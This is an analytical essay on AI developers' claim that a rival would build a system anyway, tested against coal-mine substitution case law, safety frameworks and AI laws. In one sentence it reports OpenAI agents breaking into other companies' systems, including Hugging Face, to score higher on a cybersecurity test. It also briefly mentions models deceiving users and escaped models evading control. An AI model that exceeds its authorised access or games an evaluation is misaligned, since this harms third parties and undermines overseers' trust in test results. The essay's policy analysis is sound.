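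The responsibility objection defeats the claim that a replaceable mine doesn't cause its emissions, so there is no excuse for leaving those emissions out of the assessment. But the objection doesn't settle whether to approve the mine. Refusing the mine might influence other governments, which is a reason to lower the estimated substitution rate, but nobody has shown by how much.

The defence is hardest to answer when existing foreign mines could supply the same coal at the same cost and with the same emissions, and the government says plainly that it wants the jobs at home. A refusal on climate grounds would then have to rest on a law or a moral judgement that the harm is unacceptable whoever causes it.

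## When do AI developers say that someone else will build it, and do any rules accept it?

In May 2015, a few months before he helped found OpenAI, Sam Altman told Elon Musk in an email that he thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If AI was coming anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI.

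This is an early replaceability claim, in which an AI developer argues that its restraint would not lower risk because a rival would build or release an equivalent system. Developers make the claim in several forms, which need different evidence. The simplest is that a rival will build the same thing, which is perfect substitution applied to AI. A more ambitious form is that the rival would be less careful, so restraint would make the world more dangerous. This resembles the argument that foreign coal is dirtier, and it can succeed even if replacement is incomplete. The most modest form is that an equivalent is already available, so releasing another adds little risk. Because this form is about the present, outsiders can check it by testing existing systems.

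### What developers have said

Anthropic mainly argues that a less careful rival would otherwise build the technology. The constitution it published in January 2026 for its Claude models calls the company's strategy a bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, safety-focused developers should be at the frontier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that not building the technology either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly for the same reason. He also argued that the overall risk from AI could be lower with a company run as he intended Anthropic to be than without it.

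That last claim is about net risk, so it depends on more than a forecast that rivals will build powerful AI. Anthropic must also improve the industry's safety by enough to outweigh the risk it adds by speeding the industry up. Amodei says it does this by competing on safety, so that other companies copy its practices to attract staff and customers. But he concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". If so, substitution is not perfect, because rivals would have made some of their progress later without Anthropic.

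In its 2018 charter, OpenAI used the same reasoning to justify stopping. It promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing and help. On this view, the prospect of someone else building it justifies continuing only if that developer is careless.

Developers also use the argument against proposed laws. In August 2024 OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, opposed California's SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models guard against catastrophic harm. He warned that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. This is a leakage argument, much like the one Gloucester Resources made about mines in India and Indonesia. The governor vetoed the bill the following month. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that the race for AI would be "effectively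 over" if Chinese developers could train on any data they liked while American companies lost the right to use copyrighted work.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the modest version of the claim in July 2024, when he defended releasing model weights, the trained parameters that let people run a model on their own computers. He argued that people should judge a model by whether it could help someone do more harm than they could with information quickly found through a search engine. He added that keeping weights secret would not stop China from getting them, because its spies could steal them. The search-engine comparison can be tested, but the argument about spies is another forecast, which a developer can weaken by improving its security.

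By mid-2026 several leading figures were saying that developers should slow down together. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of other companies, including the AI company Hugging Face, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the breach led OpenAI to pause its model training, and Altman said afterwards that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to prepare. The comparison to a prisoner's dilemma also fits the two mines that cite each other. Each company may be right that stopping alone would achieve little, while all of them would prefer that everyone slowed down.

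Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports a similar view from Anthropic, that a pause would hold only if the leading labs took part and could credibly show that they had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, doubted that this was a genuine call to slow down and thought that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to keep going at full speed. Making restraint conditional on other labs is reasonable if they would otherwise keep going, but it requires nothing of a company until they agree.

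### Competitor clauses in the safety frameworks

Most leading developers publish a framework that sets out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what safeguards they will apply. Several of these frameworks have allowed the developer to do less if its competitors do less.

OpenAI has the most detailed policy on when a rival's release can justify weaker safeguards. Its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets it lower its safeguards if another developer releases a system with "High" or "Critical" capabilities, the framework's two danger ratings, without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

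The requirement to keep safeguards stricter than the rival's prevents two companies from repeatedly weakening theirs in response to each other. Suppose companies A and B both follow OpenAI's rule. If A relaxes its safeguards because B's are weak, A's must still be stricter than B's, so B cannot cite A as a reason to relax further.

Anthropic's earlier clause had no such floor. In versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy from October 2024, a footnote allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent measures. The stated reason was that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If it lowered its safeguards, Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

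In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its promise to stop training when its safeguards fell short. The new text separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the world could become less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace. This replaceability claim, previously an exception in a footnote, is now part of the reasoning behind the whole policy. According to Time magazine, Anthropic now commits to delaying development if its leaders think both that it is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

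Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 was vaguer. The company wrote that some safeguards benefit society much less unless every relevant developer adopts them, and that its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same. That argument is plausible for protecting model weights, since a thief who can't steal one company's model may steal another's. It is a weaker reason for a company not to monitor its own model for signs that the model is deceiving users.

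Under its framework of February 2025, Meta would stop developing a model if the model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic attack and Meta could not reduce the risk. A model that only matched what attackers could already get elsewhere would not meet the first condition, however dangerous it was.

| Framework | Evidence about rivals | Disclosure | Outside check of the claim |
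|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Rigorous confirmation, and a finding that overall risk would not meaningfully rise | Public acknowledgement, and information showing that OpenAI's safeguards are still stronger | None required |
| Anthropic, October 2024 (since replaced) | No standard set | Acknowledgement of the overall risk | None required |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Its leaders' view of whether it is ahead | Regular risk reports | Outside review of some risk reports |
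| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | No standard set | None specific to the clause | None required |
| Meta, February 2025 | Its own assessment of what the model uniquely enables | None specific to the clause | None required |

Meta's approach is the hardest for an outsider to see in use. OpenAI has to announce that it is relaxing a safeguard, but under Meta's definition the model does not count as critical, so a company using that definition has no safeguard to relax.

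OpenAI's clause may change. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising the framework after its Astra model came close to the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* said that the model had met the threshold and needed stronger safeguards, but still linked to the April 2025 framework.

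Outside evaluators could check some of these claims. Amodei has committed Anthropic to giving an independent team roughly the access that employees have. That team could see whether Anthropic follows its own policy, but not how far a competitor has got with an unreleased model. Evaluators would need similar access to several companies at once to check a claim about rivals.

### What the laws allow

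No court or regulator has yet ruled on whether an AI developer may discount a model's risk because a rival would build or release an equivalent. The main AI laws don't mention the argument by name, but their definitions differ in how far they could allow it.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, comes closest to dealing with this argument. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risk from information that a model gives users if substantially similar information is publicly available from a source "other than a foundation model". A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model of the kind behind chatbots. Under this exception, a developer can point to textbooks and websites, as Zuckerberg did, but not to a rival's foundation model.

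That wording prevents the easiest way for standards to keep falling. If rivals' models counted as public sources, then once one company released a model that explained how to make a pathogen, every later company would be excused for doing the same.

SB 53 leaves developers another way to use the substitution argument, because they write their own frameworks. The state can penalise a company for breaking its published commitments, but relaxing a safeguard under a clause like OpenAI's doesn't break them. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days. The law also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that falsely said its rivals already offered an equally dangerous model might break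 that rule, but a mistaken forecast about what rivals would do next probably would not.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a developer from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Under that wording, a developer could have argued that a risk is not unreasonable if it exists anyway. The governor signed the act on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and the amended act follows California's disclosure model much more closely.

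The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks to things like public health and safety. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which Meta declined to sign. Signatories must decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, allow a safety margin, and not go ahead if the risk is too high. The code does not expressly relax these requirements when a competitor has gone ahead.

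The code does allow one comparison with other models. A signatory can do less testing, and skip some outside evaluation, if its model is at least as safe as a reference model that has already passed a full assessment. Citing a dangerous rival wouldn't help, because the reference model has to be safe. The developer would also need to know in detail how the reference model works, and developers rarely know that about a competitor's model. The weakness, again, is that signatories set their own criteria for acceptable risk. A company could try to count only the risk its model adds to what rivals already cause, and the European Commission's AI Office would have to decide whether to accept that.

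Federal law in the United States could settle the question more directly. In November 2026 Amodei proposed principles for legislation that would let the government block a model's release, or its training and use inside a company, if it presented "an unacceptable risk to the public". His wording leaves open whether officials should measure the risk from the model itself or only what it adds to the risk from rivals. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, supports the power in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), but expects contested judgement calls because risk assessment is still immature. If Congress left the point open, the first company blocked would have a strong reason to argue that its model added no risk beyond that from rivals.

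### How quickly do rivals catch up?

A replaced tonne of coal does the same damage as the original. A replaced AI model arrives later, and the delay may be worth something if people use it to fix security flaws or improve safeguards. The useful measure for AI is therefore a length of time. Suppose a developer is L days ahead of its nearest rival and stops for D days, while the rival carries on as before. Somebody then reaches the next level of capability later than they otherwise would have, by

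delay = the smaller of D and L.

A company that is 90 days ahead of its rivals can delay the frontier by at most 90 days on its own, even if it stops for a year.

The best public evidence on L compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days from when a public closed model first matched each major open-weight model's score on a common index to when the open-weight model became available. The open-weight leader, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. Three earlier flagship models were 71 to 130 days behind at release, and Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, was 175 days behind.

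If every closed developer had withheld all models at or above that score, Kimi would still have reached it 64 days later, assuming that Moonshot's progress did not depend on theirs. As Raschka points out, closed developers may also have reached the score privately before they released anything, in which case their real lead was longer.

Other measures give longer lags. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones, based on the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks would take a skilled person. The task length that closed models could handle doubled every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lead meant they could do tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long. For open models, it doubled every 3.9 months. At those rates open models would catch up in about 11 months, although short-term trends in AI seldom hold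 that steadily.

The gap between open-weight and closed models is wider for hacking. Epoch AI, a research group, tracks cyber capabilities in a separate index. Alexander Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model on that index matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. A general index can therefore make a dangerous capability look easier to replace than it is. A developer that claims an equivalent model already exists should have to show that it is equivalent in the capability that causes concern.

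These figures can also be used to check whether the "already available" claim is true. On 3 December 2026 the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on Raschka's index and Kimi scored 337. A company releasing a new model could fairly say that the public already had something as capable if the new model scored 330, but not if it scored 370.

The lag between companies is probably shorter. Altman told a Senate committee in May 2025 that American models were the best in the world but not ahead by "a huge amount of time". In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a LessWrong forum post by StanislavKrym (2026), Amodei says the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

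All of these lags occurred while the leaders kept going. They might be longer if the leaders stopped, because followers can learn from the leaders' models, for example through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of another. A lab that depends on copying cannot replace a model that nobody has built. Coal is different, because a rival mine can produce coal whether or not the blocked mine opens. The size of this effect on AI lags is uncertain, because it is unclear how much of the followers' progress depends on copying.

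### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict vast amounts of text. Lifland's modelling suggests that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the six weeks. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

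The small figure is weak support for the replaceability claim, because most of the "replacement" comes from Anthropic itself. Lifland assumes that Anthropic's research and development continue during the delay. If researchers keep finding better methods for six weeks, a training run that starts in January can use them and so make up much of the lost time. In the AI Futures Project's account, the main driver of AI progress is research, which AI models increasingly do themselves. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI.

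Advances also come from outside pretraining. According to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged this as a problem with his own proposal for common limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A company can improve an existing model through further training while its next one is delayed.

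The same group's estimates for other measures show how much depends on what a company stops doing:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, and 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90-day wait of the same kind | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months to the same two milestones |
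| 15% cap on the share of computing power used to make models more capable | About a year to an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI |

The cap comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), and the other rows come from Lifland. A two-week wait can matter more than a six-week delay because the wait recurs with every new model and slows the research itself. Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment. Lifland's estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. He describes the results as highly uncertain.

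Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the AI Futures Project's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The effect is limited because researchers carry on with the best AI already in use, which is only slightly worse than the one being held back. This result does not independently support Lifland's, since both come from the same model and would share any mistake in it.

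Amodei's reasons for the delay differed from the one the modellers tested. He said that Anthropic wanted time to improve the security of the new model's weights and its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. No incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that, as part of the same effort, Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff from work on advancing its models to projects including alignment. If the work succeeds, the new model will be harder to steal and safer to use, even if the world reaches dangerous capabilities only three days later than it otherwise would. A rival's progress cannot cancel that benefit, because the benefit concerns Anthropic's own model.

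Amodei also called six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close. That may be true of the commercial cost, but Lifland's estimate is a good reason not to count the delay as much of a global slowdown. In September, Amodei had argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not provide that much time.

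Lifland goes further. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. If China refused and was determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing. He therefore accepts a version of the replaceability claim too, but only after the United States has tested whether China would stop.

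## Which of the courts' tests can a regulator apply to AI developers?

A regulator with the power to refuse an AI system would decide the application itself, as Preston did at Rocky Hill, so it could weigh the evidence on the replaceability claim. The coal judgments suggest six questions it could ask.

No published work appears to apply those judgments to AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* compares AI labs with oil companies, but it is about how closely AI safety researchers mix with the people building AI. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) comes closer. This policy brief for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, examines when a developer can fairly lower its safeguards because a rival's are weaker.

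### Which rival, and by when?

The Bureau of Land Management (BLM) lost in the Tenth Circuit partly because it had no evidence that other mines could replace the coal. The environmental groups had given BLM no facts about the market, but they still won because BLM was relying on the assumption. An AI regulator could likewise put the burden of proof on a developer that claims a rival would build the same system anyway, and ask it to name the rival, the capability the rival will match and the date.

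A developer can sometimes compare its model with a rival's that is already out. The UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found it about as good at cyberattacks as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The comparison is much harder when the rival's model is unreleased. Williams and colleagues point out that a developer would have to judge the rival's capabilities and safeguards, often from press releases and selective test results. Developers struggle to assess even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stricter protections before it had determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them.

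The date also depends on the benchmark. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Developers can tune a model to a public benchmark, even by accident, so the longer figure is probably the better guide. A regulator should ask for results on a benchmark that neither company has seen.

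### Is the replacement full or partial?

GPT-5.5 matched one version of Mythos Preview but not the next one. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the newer version took over a simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the newer version also completed the test on a second network, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

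Equal scores don't guarantee equal risk either. Williams and colleagues argue that a developer who says terrorists could already get the same help from a rival's model is assuming that the terrorists know about that model, can easily switch to it, and would gain nothing from using both. They consider the first two assumptions questionable and the last unlikely. For example, an attacker who uses a well-known closed model may lack the hardware to run an open one.

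Harms to ordinary users, such as bad medical advice, depend on how many people use unsafe systems. A second unsafe system adds to the harm unless all its users come from the first.

### Does the developer's own material contradict the claim?

BLM undermined its own case by saying that the replacement coal would cost more. Gloucester Resources' own evidence also undermined its claim about the mine's benefits. Its economist valued the mine's royalties at A$63.4 million, using higher coal prices than the company's market expert had forecast. According to the Land and Environment Court of New South Wales, the economist accepted at the hearing that the market expert's prices were probably more accurate, and Preston found that the royalties would probably be less than A$57 million.

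An AI regulator could compare a developer's submission with its investor presentations, board papers and plans for buying computing power. A developer that tells investors it is a year ahead should have to explain why it tells the regulator that a rival will ship the same system in three months. It may have a good explanation, since a company can lead in sales or ease of use while its rivals already have the capability that worries the regulator. Internal forecasts are better evidence than public boasts because the company spends its own money based on them.

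### Would the rival need the same regulator's permission?

Many of the mines that might have replaced BLM's coal would probably have needed leases from BLM. An AI regulator has similar power over a developer's domestic rivals. If it would refuse a rival's system too, it can't count that system as a replacement. Otherwise the two applications would justify each other, like the two mines that cite each other. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that if companies are allowed to count the systems they expect from competitors, each could behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

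Foreign rivals are harder to deal with. Preston suggested that India or Indonesia might follow Australia's example, but he had little evidence for this, and an AI regulator would have little more evidence that other countries would follow its lead. Governments can, however, reach developers abroad by restricting the supply of advanced chips. A witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that the AI race could not continue at its current pace if nobody could get huge numbers of chips and the energy to run them. The witness also thought that "If we don't do it, somebody else will" was part of the companies' motivation.

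Open-weight models are the hardest case, because nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A government that leaves a replacement legal is in a weak position to object when a developer cites that replacement in its defence.

### Are benefits counted on the same basis as risks?

The New South Wales guidelines measure a mine's costs and benefits against the same base case and deduct what the land, labour and capital could have earned elsewhere. Gloucester Resources' first economic study found no net benefit to workers.

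If a rival would ship an equivalent AI system three months later, patients and programmers would get most of the benefits anyway, including any cures the system might help to find. The developer can therefore claim only three months of those benefits, along with any extra profit and tax revenue for its home country.

Gloucester Resources couldn't justify its emissions by the world's need for steel, because other mines could supply the coal. An AI developer faces the same difficulty if it claims that society needs its system but would get an equivalent without it.

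### Would the risk be unacceptable whoever caused it?

A regulator could apply Preston's principle that an unacceptable harm stays unacceptable whoever causes it directly to AI, without predicting what rivals would do. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had caused more deaths. They also describe a worker who became ill after exposure to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause the illness. Each company could say that the worker would have become ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all of them liable.

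The principle requires someone to decide what counts as unacceptable. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, notes that many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. Even assuming companies and governments took cost-effective precautions, the experts put five of 24 AI risks above that level. These estimates are for AI as a whole, so a limit for a single system would have to be much lower.

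Looking only at added risk is a sensible way to decide how much testing a model needs. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that a model adds very little risk if it merely repeats capabilities that are cheap and accessible elsewhere, and that the most intensive checks should go to open-weight releases that exceed the most capable closed models. Added risk is less safe as a rule for approving models, because each approved model can become part of the baseline for judging the next.

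If a regulator lets each new model add up to 10% to the existing risk, ten models that each add the full 10% will raise the risk to about 2.6 times its starting level (1.1^10), even though every model passed. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of this kind of exponential growth, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that total risk could rise undetected. A developer could also pass by releasing models more often, with a smaller increase in risk each time, as the LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* points out.

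A fixed baseline avoids this problem. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes the option of comparing every new model with a world that has only 2023 technology. Developers' policies are inconsistent about whether they use such a baseline or one that includes the riskiest models already available. The limit should also be an absolute amount rather than a percentage, because, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* explains, a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

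### An illustrative example

In this example with made-up numbers, an unsafe AI system carries a 1% chance of catastrophe per year of deployment. If the regulator refuses to approve it, there is an 80% chance that a rival ships the same system after three months, and otherwise nobody ships it that year. The rival's system would run for three-quarters of the year, so the risk without the developer is 0.8 × 0.75 × 1%, or 0.6%. The developer therefore adds 0.4 percentage points of risk, not zero.

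More generally, let p be the chance that the rival ships, t the share of the year its system would run, and k its danger relative to the developer's system. Then

net contribution = 1% × (1 − p × t × k).

This is the coal formula with p × t as the substitution rate, which here is 60%.

| Assumption | Risk if refused | Net contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Rival is certain to ship after three months | 0.75% | 0.25% |
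| Rival's system is twice as dangerous | 1.2% | −0.2% |
| Rival also needs approval, so its chance of shipping falls to 20% | 0.15% | 0.85% |
| Rival needs approval and its system is twice as dangerous | 0.3% | 0.7% |

The negative figure reflects the AI version of the argument that foreign coal is dirtier. With a substitution rate of 60%, approval lowers the total risk only if the rival's system is at least 67% more dangerous. If the regulator also controls the rival, even a system twice as dangerous isn't enough.

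These figures assume that approving the developer's system keeps the rival's off the market. This is roughly right for coal, where a steelworks that buys from one mine buys less from another. But AI companies regularly release competing systems within weeks of each other. If the rival would release its system after three months whatever the regulator decided, and the two risks add together, the total risk is 1.6% with approval and 0.6% without it, so the developer's net contribution is the full 1%. A developer therefore has to show that the rival would not release its system if the developer went ahead, not just that a rival exists.

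### Where the comparison with coal breaks down

Economists have roughly measured how coal buyers and mines respond to price. Nobody has comparable figures for AI, so the 80% in the example would in practice be a guess. A regulator can still try a range of guesses. If the rival's chance of shipping is between 50% and 100%, the net contribution is between about 0.63% and 0.25%, so it stays above zero. The argument that the rival would be more dangerous is far more sensitive to the guess. If the rival's system is twice as dangerous, the net contribution over the same range runs from plus 0.25% to minus 0.5%, and is negative above about 67%. A regulator should want much better evidence for that argument.

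Refusing an AI system mostly delays the risk, whereas refusing a mine keeps some coal in the ground. If the rival is certain to ship after three months, the 0.25% in the table is the risk removed by that delay. Suppose, in the original example, safety researchers use the three months to make the rival's system half as dangerous. The risk after refusal falls to 0.3%, and the developer's net contribution rises to 0.7%. If nobody uses the delay productively, the net contribution stays at 0.4%.

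A new mine lowers the price of coal, which discourages other mines, but a new AI model can help its competitors. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes three ways for labs with less computing power to close the gap. They can invent better methods, copy the leaders' innovations, or use the leaders' models. The last two depend on the leaders going first.

This can make a developer's net contribution larger than the risk from its own system. Suppose the rival has an 80% chance of shipping if it can learn from the developer's release, but only 50% if it can't. If the risks add up, the total risk is 1.6% with approval and 0.375% without it. Approval therefore adds about 1.2 percentage points, of which the developer's own system accounts for only 1. In an ordinary coal market, a mine's net emissions can't exceed its gross emissions unless its coal displaces something cleaner, such as gas.

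Catastrophic risks don't add up like emissions either. Two independent 1% risks combine to 1.99%, close to a simple sum, but larger risks overlap more. A commenter on *marginal risk is bs* imagined three developers, each with an independent 80% chance of building a superintelligence capable of killing everyone. The first superintelligence built decides the outcome for everyone, and it has only a 10% chance of being safe enough. The chance of catastrophe is 89.28% with three developers and 86.4% with two, so the third adds only 2.88 percentage points.

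Each of the three developers could truthfully report that it adds 2.88 points. Together they would report 8.64 points, leaving more than 80 points uncounted. Net accounting therefore leaves out the most risk when the danger is greatest. A regulator could avoid this by assessing the developers together, or by assigning each a third of the total, about 30 points, which is its Shapley value here.

The risks may not be independent, however. The second and third systems add even less risk if all three would fail because of the same flaw. But if they would fail in different ways, their failures could make each other worse. Williams and colleagues suggest that several escaped models might exchange code and become harder to control.

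The last difference is that NEPA required BLM to compare leasing the coal with not leasing it, while most AI laws don't require anyone to compare releasing a system with withholding it. California's SB 53, for instance, doesn't ask a developer to forecast what rivals would do if it held back. Williams and colleagues think the EU's Code of Practice lets developers judge their security measures against open models, but they find it unclear whether the same applies to other safety measures.

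BLM was also a government agency and had to give rational reasons for its decisions, which a private developer generally doesn't have to do. If a US regulator approved a system because it accepted a replaceability claim, opponents could challenge the approval for lack of evidence, as they did in the coal case. They couldn't use the same law against a developer that relied on the claim in its own safety framework. Legislators could change this by requiring any developer that relies on the claim to file evidence for it.

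### The careful developer's reply

A developer's best reply is that it is more careful than its rivals, so the world is safer if it builds the technology first. A commenter made this point against the post *marginal risk is bs*, saying that people who work at AI companies think they are improving the odds and don't defend themselves by claiming to add only a little risk.

To support this reply, a developer first needs evidence that its rivals are more dangerous. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) provides some. The institute, which has campaigned for a pause in AI development, gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F. These grades measure policies and practices, and nobody knows how a grade translates into a chance of catastrophe. The gap is also narrower on existential safety, the category that matters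 most here, where no company scored above D+.

The developer also has to show that it displaces the careless rival instead of joining it. Suppose the rival's system in the example is twice as dangerous and the risks add up. Approval then lowers the total risk only if it cuts the rival's chance of shipping from 80% to below about 13%. One company could have that effect in an industry where the leader takes nearly the whole market. Some economists expect AI to become such an industry, because training is expensive and companies with more users collect more data. Goldstein and Salib (2026) disagree in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*. If they are right, careful and careless companies will both keep selling, and this part of the reply is weak.

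A careful company might still reduce the risk if its rivals copied its safety practices. The Future of Life Institute's grades provide little evidence of this so far. Of the eight companies it graded both in summer 2026 and the previous winter, four got a lower grade in summer and only Meta got a higher one. The institute also found that even the leading companies were retreating from earlier safety commitments. But half a year is a short time, and the grades might have fallen further if no careful company had been competing. A developer that wants credit for its influence should be able to point to particular safeguards that rivals adopted after it did, and explain why they wouldn't have adopted them anyway.

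The developer has a simpler way to benefit from being careful. Just as a mining company could commit to offsetting its emissions, an AI developer could accept outside testing and specific safeguards as conditions of approval. If those cut its system's risk from 1% to 0.1%, the regulator could approve the system on its own merits, without forecasting what anyone else would do.
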